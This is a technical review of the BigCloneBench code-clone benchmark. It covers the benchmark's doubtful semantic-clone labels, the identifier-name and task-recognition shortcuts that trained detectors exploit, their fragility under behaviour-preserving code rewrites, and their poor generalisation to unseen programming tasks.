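This produced 8,915,130 clone pairs and 288,367 non-clone pairs, though some releases are smaller. About 95% of the clone pairs are WT3/T4, compared with almost 99% in the 2014 version. Two rejected methods never form a non-clone pair, because they could still be clones of each other. The benchmark therefore labels only about 0.3% of the pairs that its candidate methods could form, and whether the rest are clones is unknown.

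All of the human judgement went into step 4. For the first version, three judges spent 216 hours on 59,688 methods, or about 13 seconds per method. Svajlenko and colleagues wrote that their approach required several judges, but they had so far used only one for each functionality and planned to add two more. In the full version, a single judge still decided 88% of the methods.

BigCloneBench's creators probably judged methods instead of pairs to save time. Judging the methods took 134 hours, whereas judging the Copy File pairs one at a time, at 13 seconds each, would have taken about 17,000 hours.

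### A file copy and an FTP upload

Copy File is by far the largest functionality. The search found 37,102 candidates, of which one judge accepted 3,084 and rejected 34,018. With the six exemplars, that makes 3,090 accepted methods, and the number of clone pairs is

3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505

This one functionality supplies more than half of the benchmark's clone pairs and 6 × 34,018 = 204,108 of its non-clone pairs.

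The shortest exemplar is a three-line method that calls a library function to copy a file. One of the methods that the judge accepted uploads a file to an FTP server, presumably on the grounds that uploading a file involves copying it. Here is a simplified illustration of such a pair (not the benchmark's own code):

```java
static void copy(File from, File to) throws IOException {
    Files.copy(from.toPath(), to.toPath());
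}

static void upload(File report, String host) throws IOException {
    FTPClient ftp = new FTPClient();
    ftp.connect(host);
    ftp.login(USER, PASSWORD);
    try (InputStream in = new FileInputStream(report)) {
        ftp.storeFile(report.getName(), in);
    }
    ftp.disconnect();
}
```

Because the judge accepted the upload method as an implementation of Copy File, step 5 labels it a clone of the exemplar and of the 3,088 other accepted methods. Neither the upload method nor the exemplar could replace the other, so the pair would be of no use to a programmer looking for duplicated code to merge.

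The upload method is also accepted for a second functionality, connecting to an FTP server. It is therefore a clone of both the methods that copy files and the methods that connect to FTP servers, even though a pair with one method from each group usually has no label. The released data contain 209 methods that belong to more than one functionality.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found other accepted Copy File methods that are even further from the specification. One prints a configuration file to the standard output. Another copies a file somewhere in its 762 lines. A third only stores a long string in a hash table, and the string contains source code that includes file operations. At least 330 of the accepted methods do not contain the word "file", which suggests that some of them copy data between streams that aren't files.

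The judge clearly mislabelled the hash-table method, but the label on the 762-line method follows the instructions, which allowed any amount of other work. The type labels don't help filter out such cases. A three-line method can share at most 0.4% of the lines of a 762-line one, so the pair goes into WT3/T4, together with any real Type-4 clones. In effect, this category contains every pair whose methods share a functionality label but little text.

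### Why pairing multiplies errors

Each method wrongly accepted as Copy File creates 3,089 doubtful clone pairs, because it is paired with every other accepted method. More generally, if a fraction q of the accepted methods are correctly labelled, both methods are correctly labelled in only about q² of the pairs.

BigCloneBench's creators estimated that at least 15% of its clones are subjective or wrong, because judges disagreed on 14.5% of the methods that more than one judge reviewed. But that rate is for single methods, and each clone is a pair. If 15% of the accepted methods were wrong, about 28% of the pairs (1 − 0.85²) would include at least one wrong method.

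The effect is much larger if we require the functionality to be the method's main purpose, which is closer to what people usually mean by a semantic clone. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul applied this criterion to 779 accepted methods, and both agreed that 189 (24%) met it. Squaring 24% gives about 6%, so we should expect the two methods to share a main purpose in roughly 6% of the pairs.

### How many of the clone pairs are clones?

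Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found almost exactly that share. The 779 methods came from the same pairs, so the match is a check on the arithmetic, not independent evidence. They drew 406 WT3/T4 clone pairs at random, roughly in proportion to the size of each functionality but with at least one pair from each, and both checked whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose. They first posted the study in May 2025. In the revised 2026 version, accepted by *Empirical Software Engineering*, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs are mislabelled (confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%).

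According to the 2025 version, the two researchers at first disagreed on 42 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48, usually considered moderate. After discussing the 42 pairs, they accepted only 4 as clones. Even if all 42 counted as clones, 84% of the labels would still be wrong, so any bias the researchers had as critics of the benchmark would not change the result much.

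They also gave the pairs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, along with their definition of functional similarity. Its answers differed from theirs on 12 pairs. They decided that GPT-4o was right about two of these, including one with a palindrome test containing a logical error that both researchers had missed. An earlier, smaller study by the same two researchers, *BigCloneBench considered harmful for machine learning* (2022), had put the share of wrong labels at 86%.

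Their criterion is strict in some ways. For Copy File, they rejected methods that convert the data, methods that read or write a stream other than a file, and unit tests. They also rejected a pair that GPT-4o had called similar, in which one method copies a file and the other is a complete program for copying a file. I expect many programmers would agree with GPT-4o on that pair. The criterion is lenient in other ways. They accepted pairs in which one method computes an MD5 hash and the other a SHA-1 hash, although the two never give the same output.

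The 93.9% average also depends heavily on a few large functionalities. Copy File supplied 211 of the 406 pairs, and only 10 of those passed. In the 2025 results, 28 functionalities supplied a single pair each, and 6 of these 28 pairs were clones. This sample is too small to conclude much from, but it suggests that the error rate may be lower in a training set with equal numbers of pairs from each functionality, like the one Kitsios and colleagues built. The CodeXGLUE subset takes its labels from BigCloneBench, so it has the same problem, though nobody in this study measured its error rate separately.

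Type-1, Type-2 and the closer Type-3 pairs are much less affected, because they are textually similar and the usual definitions of those types require only textual similarity.

### What this does to published scores

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul searched five digital libraries for papers that mention BigCloneBench and found 179 that use it as a dataset. They used GPT-4o to extract how each paper used the data, and Krinke checked the answers by hand. In the revised version, they count 128 of the 179 papers as potentially affected because their results depend on the WT3/T4 labels being right. The first version counted 139.

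BigCloneBench's mislabeling of WT3/T4 pairs mostly does not undermine studies of conventional detectors. These studies usually report very low recall on such pairs and explain that their tools do not target them. Since most of the pairs are not clones under the stricter criterion, the tools' real recall is probably higher than reported.

A neural model can reach an F1 of 0.95 even if most of the labels are wrong, because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels. The score measures how well the model reproduces that procedure. It is little evidence that the model would do either well or badly on pairs with the same main purpose.

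The 2025 version of the study went too far when it recalculated a paper's results. The paper had reported 99.8% precision and 88.3% recall on WT3/T4 pairs. Assuming that 93.3% of the clone labels are wrong, the study calculated a true precision of 6.7% and a true recall of 5.9%. The precision is about right, since it could not be higher than about 8%, but the recall doesn't follow. The model missed 11.7% of the labelled clones. If only 6.7% of the labelled clones are real, it could have found all of the real ones or none of them.

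That version also included the claim that high F1 scores indicate overfitting to quirks of the dataset. The revised version omits this claim, which seems right to me, because the researchers ran no transfer experiment. Their study shows that the labels are a poor guide to semantic similarity, but it can't show how much of the drop in scores on other benchmarks comes from the labels.

The revised version includes a test that does not rely on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. It measures how well the embedding similarity of two pieces of code separates a dataset's labelled clones from its labelled non-clones. The AUC was 0.75 on BigCloneBench, meaning that a random clone pair was less similar than a random non-clone pair about a quarter of the time. On six other datasets, the AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00.

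Either wrong clone labels or difficult non-clones would produce the AUC of 0.75. BigCloneBench's rejected methods matched the same keyword search as the accepted ones, so a non-clone of a file-copying method is likely to read and write data as well. Many other datasets use solutions to different tasks as their non-clones, and these are much easier to tell apart. The AUC therefore supports the critics but doesn't prove them right. It does show that BigCloneBench's labels depend on something other than overall similarity. The trained models, with F1 scores near 0.95, must have learned that property or something correlated with it.

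### Did researchers misuse the benchmark?

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul call using BigCloneBench for semantic clone detection a misuse and write that the dataset was never intended for it. As support, they cite *BigCloneBench: A Retrospective and Roadmap*, by the dataset's creators, Jeffrey Svajlenko and Chanchal Roy. That paper and the critics' first paper both appeared at a 2022 workshop on software clones (IEEE, 2022).

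BigCloneBench's creators mostly used it to measure the recall of conventional tools, and it works well for that. If two methods share a functionality and at least half of their text, a clone detector should arguably find them, whatever else they do. The critics agree, and they still recommend the benchmark for Type-1 to Type-3 clones.

However, BigCloneBench's creators, Svajlenko and colleagues, had also called it "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors" in 2014, because its clones come from particular functionalities. They also wrote that all the accepted bubble sort methods are semantically similar. This is fairly plausible for bubble sort, because a method that contains a bubble sort often does little else. It is less plausible for copying a file, which is more often one step in a larger job.

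Later descriptions did not correct the impression. The abstract of Svajlenko and Roy's 2021 book chapter, on Svajlenko's website, describes a benchmark of semantic clones "across the full spectrum of syntactical similarity". The announcement of Roy's 2018 talk, *Clone Detection and Benchmarking in Big Code*, advertised more than eight million manually validated clone pairs, but the judges had validated only individual methods, not pairs. Researchers can hardly be blamed for believing these descriptions, so I think "misuse" is too harsh a word. Roy has since become more cautious. In a 2024 study, Pinku, Roy and their colleagues consider BigCloneBench less than ideal for judging models, partly because it has few semantic clones, a view close to the critics'.

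The best reply to the 93.9% figure is that it depends on the definition. The creators' estimate of 15% and the critics' estimate of 94% are compatible because the creators asked whether a method contains the functionality, while the critics asked whether the functionality is the method's purpose. Kitsios and colleagues use another definition, which requires a functionality to be intricate enough that a developer would rather reuse the code than rewrite it. By that standard, even the three-line exemplar for Copy File, which consists of one library call, might not qualify.

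But the reply does not make the labels suitable for training semantic clone detectors. The creators define Type-4 clones as code that implements the same functionality, and a file copy and an FTP upload don't do that under any ordinary reading.

### Where the definitions collide

The table applies BigCloneBench's rule, the critics' criterion, and FEMPD's rule of equivalent behaviour to the same pairs.

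| Pair of methods | Contain the same functionality | Same main purpose | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two file copies, one using a library call and one using a loop | Clone | Clone | Clone, if signatures and results match |
| A file copy and an FTP upload | Clone | Not a clone | Not a clone |
| An MD5 hash and a SHA-1 hash | Clone | Clone | Not a clone |
| The recursive and loop versions of Fibonacci, which differ for negative n | Clone | Clone | Not a clone, if a test or a judge catches the difference |

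SeSaMe's rule is probably closest to the second column. The rules for SemanticCloneBench and the contest collections probably are too, because the main purpose of the code is usually to answer a particular Stack Overflow question or solve a particular contest problem. The same goes for OJClone, a dataset of C programs that solve 104 problems. Kitsios and colleagues describe any two correct solutions to the same problem in OJClone as a clone pair.

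A model that had perfectly learned BigCloneBench's rule, which counts two methods as clones if they share some substantial step, would still do badly on FEMPD. The methods in each of FEMPD's non-clone pairs probably passed the same tests, so they would nearly always share such a step, and the model would call them clones. It would make the same mistake on many of SeSaMe's non-clone pairs, whose methods have similar documentation comments. A different architecture would not fix these errors, because the benchmarks define clones differently.

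CodeBERT's results on these two sets look like this, with very high recall and precision barely above the share of clones.

The difference in definitions does not explain other results. A looser definition should lead to false alarms, not missed clones, yet CodeT5 missed most of the clones in SeSaMe. In SemanticCloneBench, the non-clones are answers to different questions, which should seldom share a substantial step. A model that could recognise shared steps in any code should therefore do well there despite the difference in definitions, but none of the five neural models in the zero-shot study beat the always-clone baseline. The conflict between definitions probably accounts for much of the false alarms on FEMPD and SeSaMe, but for much less of the drop in scores elsewhere. The models do not seem to have learned to recognise shared steps in general. They may have learned to recognise the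 particular steps behind the 43 functionalities, or features of the data that happen to correlate with the labels.

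## Which shortcuts can a model learn from BigCloneBench?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset but has little to do with the skill the dataset is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems come from models learning shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) explains that an image classifier, for example, may rely on a picture's background or texture instead of the object in it. If the wolves in a set of photographs mostly stand in snow, a network can tell them from dogs by detecting snow. This works just as well on test photographs from the same set, so the problem only shows up on other photographs, such as one of a wolf on grass.

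BigCloneBench has several features of this kind. The best studied are identifier names, meaning the names of variables, types and methods.

### Identifier names

*Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of BigCloneBench's clone pairs share names that do not occur in its non-clone pairs. Methods that log in to an FTP server tend to contain `FTPClient`, `login` and `getReplyCode`. Methods that compute an MD5 hash contain `MessageDigest` and `digest`, and bubble sorts contain `temp` and `swapped`.

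To measure this, they listed the 20 most frequent names in each of the ten functionalities in BigCloneBench's first version. They then compared every two lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of names in both lists by the number in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The average was 0.038, so two lists of 20 names typically share one or two. For OJClone, the set of student solutions in C, it was 0.469, or about 13 shared names. Students call their loop variables `i` and `j` whatever the problem is. Some of the difference comes from how BigCloneBench's creators found their methods, since a keyword search favours methods with similar names. But some of it would exist in any collection of production code, because most programs that use FTP call an FTP library.

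Yu and colleagues then built a deliberately bad detector, Linear-Model, to find out how far names alone would get. It parses a method into a syntax tree but keeps only the set of distinct labels in the tree, such as `copy`, `src`, `String` and `IOException`. It discards their order, how often they occur and how they nest. (The set also includes structural labels such as `ForStatement`, so the input is not quite names alone.) Linear-Model converts each label to a vector, applies one learned linear transformation, and takes the largest value in each of 100 dimensions. This gives a single vector φ(C) for a snippet C. The score of a pair is the cosine of its two vectors, and training minimises

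Σ (cos(φ(Cᵢ), φ(Cⱼ)) − yᵢⱼ)²

where yᵢⱼ is 1 for a clone pair and −1 for a non-clone pair.

The 9,134 methods were divided at random into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The training set included all ten functionalities but none of the test methods. Linear-Model, which has almost no information about what the code does, got an F1 of 0.93. ASTNN and TBCCD, two networks built on syntax trees, got 0.93 and 0.95, and FA-AST, the graph model of Wang and colleagues, got the highest score, 0.96.

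On OJClone, Linear-Model scored only 0.70, while ASTNN and TBCCD scored 0.98 and 0.99. Yu and colleagues describe this as a failure, which is fair in comparison with the other models. But 0.70 is well above the score of about 0.13 for labeling every pair a clone, since only 6.7% of OJClone pairs are clones. Names are therefore informative in OJClone too, though much less so than in BigCloneBench.

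### Recognising the task

It is a little surprising that names work so well. The rejected methods in BigCloneBench's original non-clone pairs matched the same keyword searches as the accepted ones, so names should be a poor guide to those pairs.

Most neural studies, however, use different non-clones. The first version of BigCloneBench has 258,574 non-clone pairs, far too few to balance its 6.2 million clone pairs. When some of the same researchers built TBCCD in 2019, they also built a new set of 336,498 clone pairs and 2,080,088 non-clone pairs from the 9,134 methods. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that the set labels methods from different functionalities as non-clones. Wang and colleagues used the same data for FA-AST, and Yu and colleagues used the same methods for Linear-Model.

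Later papers reused these pairs, sometimes without mentioning the change. *MAGNET* (2025), which proposes another graph-based detector, describes BigCloneBench as having 260,000 false clone pairs, but lists 947,020 in the version it uses, which follows Wang and colleagues' set-up.

The CodeXGLUE subset has the same feature. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul counted 1,170,339 non-clone pairs in it and could not find out where the extra ones came from. The test set has 415,416 pairs, exactly the number that 912 methods can form (912 × 911 / 2), and 912 is a tenth of the subset's 9,126 methods. Whoever built it apparently took a tenth of the methods and labeled every possible pair. About 358,600 of these test pairs are non-clones, more than the 288,367 in the full BigCloneBench. At least 70,000 of them must therefore be additions, and the real number is probably much higher.

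Some of the added labels are doubtful. At least 77 of the methods accepted for the functionality Copy Directory call a method named `copyFile`, and judges also accepted 19 Copy Directory methods for Copy File. BigCloneBench leaves most pairs across these two functionalities unlabelled, and a rule that labels them all non-clones will mislabel some. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also followed one method that downloads data from the web. In both derived datasets, it appears in non-clone pairs with methods from every other functionality in the first version.

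The added pairs also make the test easy, which is the larger problem. If nearly all the non-clones pair methods that perform different tasks, a model can get a high score by recognising which of a few known tasks each method performs, without comparing the two methods directly.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a model only names the task of each method, choosing from ten tasks, and is right 97% of the time. It answers "clone" when the two names match. For a clone pair, both names are right with probability 0.97² ≈ 0.94, so recall is about 0.94. A non-clone pair from two different tasks gets matching names only if the model makes a mistake and the wrong name happens to fit. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine tasks, the probability is

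2 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 9 + 8 × (0.03 / 9)² ≈ 0.0066

With 14% clones in the test, precision is about 0.96 and F1 about 0.95. This is roughly what the best neural detectors get.

If this model is given the recursive and loop versions of Fibonacci, none of its ten task names fits, so it has to put each method under whichever task that method happens to resemble. Its answer is therefore not evidence of whether the two methods do the same job.

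In this data, relying on names and recognizing the task are largely the same shortcut, because the names identify the task and the task determines the label. Yu and colleagues did not test Linear-Model on BigCloneBench's original non-clones, so it is unclear how much of its 0.93 score depends on the added pairs.

### Skewed classes and tasks

On the full dataset with its original labels, a model can score well by labelling every pair a clone. About 96.9% of the labelled pairs are clones, so Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that this baseline gets an F1 of 0.984, which is higher than any neural detector's score on the CodeXGLUE test set. The same baseline gets only 0.24 on that test set. The derived datasets penalise a constant answer, but a model can still raise its score on them by recognising the task.

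The clone pairs are also unevenly distributed across functionalities. Copy File accounts for 4,651,096 of the 8,498,894 WT3/T4 clone pairs in the released data. A detector that recognised only file copying would have a recall of about 55%. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be only 0.71, so this shortcut cannot explain scores near 0.95.

Eight functionalities supply more than 90% of BigCloneBench's clone pairs, and the 22 smallest together supply less than 1%. A detector could therefore miss every clone in those 22, about half of all the functionalities, and lose less than one percentage point of overall recall.

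### Do trained models use the names?

Linear-Model shows that names are enough for a high score, but ASTNN could reach the same score without relying on them. A better test of whether ASTNN relies on names is to change them, leave the rest of the code and the labels alone, and see whether its answers change.

Yu and colleagues created AbsBigCloneBench, a version of the data in which abstract names replace those of types, variables and the method itself. They kept operators, basic types such as `int`, member variables and calls to library methods, since those calls often implement the functionality. After the change, the average Jaccard coefficient between functionalities was 0.484, close to OJClone's.

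The table gives F1 for each combination of training and test data.

| Model | Original names in both | Abstracted names in both | Trained on original, tested on abstracted | Trained on abstracted, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| FA-AST | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Linear-Model | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

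The third column of scores is direct evidence that the neural models used names. Replacing the names with abstract ones didn't change what the code did, but it lowered the models' F1 by between 16 points (FA-AST) and 28 points (TBCCD). Part of the drop may have occurred because the abstract names weren't in the training data, but the models' answers still depended on names, since nothing else had changed.

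The models used more than names, since 0.66 is still far above the always-clone baseline of 0.24. FA-AST's score dropped the least, perhaps because its graphs explicitly represent data flow and control flow.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul warn that the results might be different with corrected labels, because most of the clone pairs are mislabelled under their criterion. This limits what can be concluded about semantic clones from the experiment. The mislabelling matters less for the question of shortcuts, because a model can use names to reproduce a wrong label as easily as a right one.

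The second and fourth columns are harder to interpret. Models trained on abstracted names did almost as well as before on both versions of the test. ASTNN may be an exception on abstracted code. The paper reports an F1 of 0.93, but the reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.82 give an F1 of 0.88. Yu and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on the code's structure.

Two of their results suggest otherwise. Linear-Model, which ignores nearly all structure, still scored 0.83 when trained and tested on abstracted code. That code still contained library calls such as `executeUpdate` and `getReplyCode`, which identify the task almost as well as the removed names. When Yu and colleagues removed every leaf of the syntax tree, including the library calls, F1 dropped to 0.73 for ASTNN, 0.66 for TBCCD and 0.77 for FA-AST. Structure alone therefore predicts many of the labels, but the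 models trained on abstracted names probably got a good part of their score from library calls.

Whether relying on library calls counts as a shortcut is debatable, since two methods that both call `MessageDigest.digest` do have something in common, and a programmer comparing them would look at those calls too. It becomes a shortcut when the model has only learned that a particular call goes with one of the benchmark's tasks, which is useless for code that does something else.

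The evidence that CodeBERT relies on identifier names is weaker. A transformer classifier normally bases its decision on the vector of a special token that summarises the whole input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) used the identifiers' vectors instead, and CodeBERT became better at detecting clones. However, an identifier's vector also reflects the code around it, so the improvement doesn't show how much the identifier's spelling matters.

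### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Other studies have combined name changes with many other edits that preserve the code's behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or replacing `i++` with `i = i + 1`. A detector of semantic clones should give the same answer after such edits.

In *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) defined 15 such changes and applied them to the 52,000 C programs in OJClone. They paired each program with its own rewritten version, so every pair was a clone. The detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.977 on the ordinary OJClone test. On the rewritten pairs, ASTNN missed 40.1% of the clones, TBCCD 32.9%, and a simple text-based network 44.2%.

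One example is a program that works out the smallest number of banknotes for a given amount. All three detectors matched it with a different solution that used division instead of repeated subtraction, but failed to match it with a lightly edited copy of itself. The edits renamed a variable, reordered some lines, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and wrote constants as sums, such as `(3+2+1)` for 6.

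These miss rates are for unusually difficult rewrites. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose changes that would fool the text-based network, and the resulting code often doesn't look like anything a person would write. The detectors had also trained on OJClone, so the result is not specific to BigCloneBench.

In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 51 code changes and tested 14 detectors against them on BigCloneBench, OJClone and solutions from Google Code Jam. They rewrote only the second snippet of each test pair, kept the training data and thresholds fixed, and chose the changes without looking at the detectors' outputs. For the contest programs, they ran the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs and found no differences in behaviour. BigCloneBench's methods can't run on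 their own, so they could only check that the rewritten code still parsed.

Of the pairings of a trained detector with one of the three datasets, 25 had an F1 above 0.90 before any changes. In 21 of them, applying all 51 changes together lowered F1 by at least 10 points. The next table shows some of the BigCloneBench results. Toma is a conventional classifier that works on token similarities, and DSFM is a tree-based network from Xu and colleagues' own group.

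| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| FA-AST | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ASTNN | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DSFM | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Toma | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

After rewriting, ASTNN had a false-positive rate of 98.6%, so it labelled almost every pair a clone. It appears to be the most robust of the six by F1 only because most pairs in its test set were clones (about 80%, as its precision and recall imply). The always-clone baseline also gets an F1 of 0.89 on such a test.

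Even ASTNN's original score is doubtful. Its code pads shorter programs to the length of the longest one in the batch, and the padding affects the result, so the result for a pair depends partly on which other programs are in the batch. When Xu and colleagues tested pairs one at a time instead of 32 at a time, F1 on the unmodified code fell from 0.96 to 0.89.

CodeBERT's loss is also partly due to its input limit, because rewriting makes code longer and CodeBERT cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. Xu and colleagues applied 46 sets of changes to clone pairs that CodeBERT had originally classified correctly. Its answer flipped in 6.4% of cases where rewriting pushed the code over the limit, compared with 0.4% where the code still fitted. For GraphCodeBERT the figures were 5.5% and 0.0%. On BigCloneBench, then, both models seem fairly insensitive to the rewrites as long as the whole method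 fits.

The two studies changed code in different ways, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large effect of names in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Yu and colleagues, who did not test CodeBERT, replaced type names, including some that hint at the task, such as `FTPClient`. Xu and colleagues' changes do not substitute one library call for another, and their renaming examples leave library types unchanged. If models trained on BigCloneBench recognise tasks mainly by library names, Yu and colleagues' changes should affect them and Xu and colleagues' should not.

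The same models were much more fragile on contest programs, which contain few distinctive library calls. On Code Jam, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.20, and 8.8% of its answers flipped even when the code fitted within its input limit. In one program, Xu and colleagues only renamed 15 identifiers, for example from `numCases` to `lie`. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had each recognised all 21 clone pairs containing this program, but recognised none after the renaming.

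GraphCodeBERT also mislabelled non-clones as clones. It had correctly rejected all 283 non-clone pairs containing another program. After Xu and colleagues wrapped five of that program's expressions in arithmetic that doesn't change their values, such as `i - 0` for `i`, the model labelled 80 of those pairs as clones.

Misleading names also affect models that never trained on clone labels. In *From Bias To Improved Prompts*, Chen, Jiang and Ahmed (2025) asked Google's large language model PaLM to classify pairs from two other datasets. They avoided BigCloneBench because of its imbalance and doubtful labels. When they asked PaLM to explain its mistakes, its explanations most often mentioned differences in function or library names and in variable names, though a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

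In a follow-up experiment, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that function and method names should not determine the answer raised PaLM's F1 on Python contest solutions from 0.845 to 0.862. A similar sentence about variable names raised it to 0.853. A general reminder that logic matters more than minor differences raised it more, to 0.899, so names were probably only one of several surface differences that misled PaLM.

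### Available shortcuts and used ones

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul make the same distinction about their own figures of 98.4% and 55%, which show that a model could take shortcuts but not that any particular model did. The same limit applies to Linear-Model's 0.93 and the naming illustration.

Experiments can show that a model uses a shortcut by changing one feature of the code and keeping the label fixed. For BigCloneBench, the clearest evidence is Yu and colleagues' test of trained ASTNN, TBCCD and FA-AST models on code with abstracted names. Xu and colleagues' renaming example shows the same reliance on names in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but only for a single Code Jam program. Their test with all 51 changes shows that the detectors depend on something in the surface of the code but doesn't identify it.

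None of these experiments isolates task recognition, because every rewritten method still performs one of the tasks from training. A cross-functionality test can isolate it by using tasks absent from training. A detector that mostly recognizes familiar tasks should lose much more of its score on that test than one that compares what two methods do.

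## What happens when the tested programming tasks were absent from training?

Neural detectors do worse on tasks that had no labelled examples in their training data. F1 falls by less than 10 points in one study's experiment and by more than 50 in another's. Much of that difference comes from how researchers split the data and how many of the test pairs were clones.

The question matters in practice because clone benchmarks cover few tasks, 43 in BigCloneBench and 104 in OJClone. Kitsios and colleagues give the example of a search through 13,000 open-source Java projects for functionalities that developers copy often enough to justify a library. The search found 56, including sorting an on-screen table. A detector is useful for such a search only if it can match code for tasks that nobody labelled in advance.

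### Dividing by pair, by method or by functionality

Researchers can randomly split either pairs or methods into training and test sets, and papers do not always make clear which was split. In the Copy File task, each of the 3,090 accepted methods belongs to 3,089 clone pairs. If a random 80% of the pairs go to training, they include about 2,470 of each method's pairs. Practically every method in the test set then also appears in training, paired with different methods.

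With BigCloneBench's original labels, this overlap can reveal the correct label. Every non-clone pair contains one of the creators' exemplar functions. For the Copy File task, all 204,108 non-clone pairs contain at least one of its six exemplars, but only 18,519 of the 4,772,505 clone pairs (0.4%) do. A detector that memorised these six methods and labelled every pair containing one "not a clone", and all other pairs "clone", would be right about every non-clone and 99.6% of the clones without comparing two methods.

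Splitting by method prevents this, because each method then appears in only one of the sets. *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities* describes this as the usual practice, and some of the common datasets are split this way. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report that TBCCD's version of BigCloneBench has 8,134 methods for training and 500 each for validation and testing.

The CodeXGLUE subset seems to follow the same rule. Lu and colleagues list 901,028 training pairs, and 415,416 pairs each for validation and testing. The test set's size suggests that it holds every possible pair from a tenth of the methods. A random draw of that many pairs from the whole subset would have included nearly all of its methods.

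The subset lists 561,521 clone pairs, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul count only 336,090 different ones, so the same pair could still appear in both the training and test sets. The repeats are probably all within the training set, though. The totals work out if the training set lists each of its clone pairs twice, for 450,862 in all, and the other two sets list theirs once. Clones would then make up 50.04% of the training pairs, about what someone would get by deliberately balancing the classes.

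Splitting a benchmark by method can still put copies of the same code in both the training and test sets. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) warns that large code collections contain many near-identical files and that testing on duplicates can inflate scores by up to 100%. Based on percentages from Wang and colleagues, the first version of BigCloneBench contains roughly 27,000 pairs of exact copies. If 80% of methods go to training and 10% to testing, each pair has a 16% chance of being split between the two.

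More importantly, splitting the data by method puts methods from every large functionality in both the training and test sets, so a test method that is new to the model usually still performs a task that was in the training data. Only splitting by functionality prevents this overlap.

### Unseen problems in OJClone

Liu, Lin and colleagues studied this question in a 2021 conference paper, *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities*. They used OJClone, which has 104 problems with 500 solutions each, and divided the problems in numerical order into six groups of 15 and one of 14. From each group they drew 30,000 training pairs, 10,000 validation pairs and 10,000 test pairs. They trained ASTNN and TBCCD on each group separately and tested them on all seven, which gives 49 combinations of training and test group for each model.

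ASTNN and TBCCD both had an average F1 of 0.96 when the training and test pairs came from the same group of problems. When tested on other groups, ASTNN averaged 0.42 and TBCCD averaged 0.48. ASTNN's F1 on unseen problems ranged from 0.25 to 0.61, depending on which groups were used for training and testing.

Liu and colleagues express this as one number, the "average F1 remaining rate", by dividing the average F1 on unseen groups by the average F1 on seen ones. The rate was 0.44 for ASTNN and 0.50 for TBCCD. A high rate does not necessarily mean a detector is good, since one that labels every pair a clone does equally badly on seen and unseen groups and would get a perfect rate of 1.

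The 0.96 is a generous baseline for measuring the drop. Liu and colleagues kept the three sets of pairs in a group disjoint, but they don't mention doing the same for the programs. A group of 15 problems has 7,500 programs, and 30,000 training pairs have 60,000 slots, so each program appears in training about eight times on average. The chance that a given program never appears is about one in 3,000. The fall from 0.96 to 0.42 therefore reflects the move to unfamiliar programs as well as to unfamiliar problems.

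The scores on unseen problems are also better than they look. Only one pair in 15 is a clone, so labeling every pair a clone gives an F1 of just 0.125. A detector with precision and recall of 0.42 on this data finds 42% of the clones and flags only about 4% of the non-clones. On a balanced test, its precision would be 0.91. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had probably learned to classify programs by problem instead of detecting clones. That may be most of what they learned, but a model that could only classify programs into the 15 known problems would be unlikely to separate clones from non-clones this well on other problems.

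Training on more problems helped. Liu and colleagues varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of training pairs at 30,000 and the share of clones at one in 15. Going from 15 to 89 problems raised average F1 on unseen problems from 0.44 to 0.61 for ASTNN and from 0.48 to 0.63 for TBCCD. ASTNN made about 80% of its gain by 45 problems, so adding more problems of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

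Unfamiliar tokens were another cause. ASTNN uses only the 3,000 most frequent tokens in its training data and replaces every other token with a single "unknown" marker, which made up 13.7% of the code on unseen problems. On programs with fewer unknown tokens (9.4%), F1 was 0.51 instead of 0.42, although such programs may also be simpler. TBCCD avoids the marker by building each token's vector from its characters. Without this feature, its F1 on unseen problems fell from 0.48 to 0.31. The original TBCCD experiments had already shown that the feature mattered little in random splits and much more when the functionalities were new. However, adding the same feature to ASTNN did not help, nor did adding a layer that aligned statements in one program with statements in the other.

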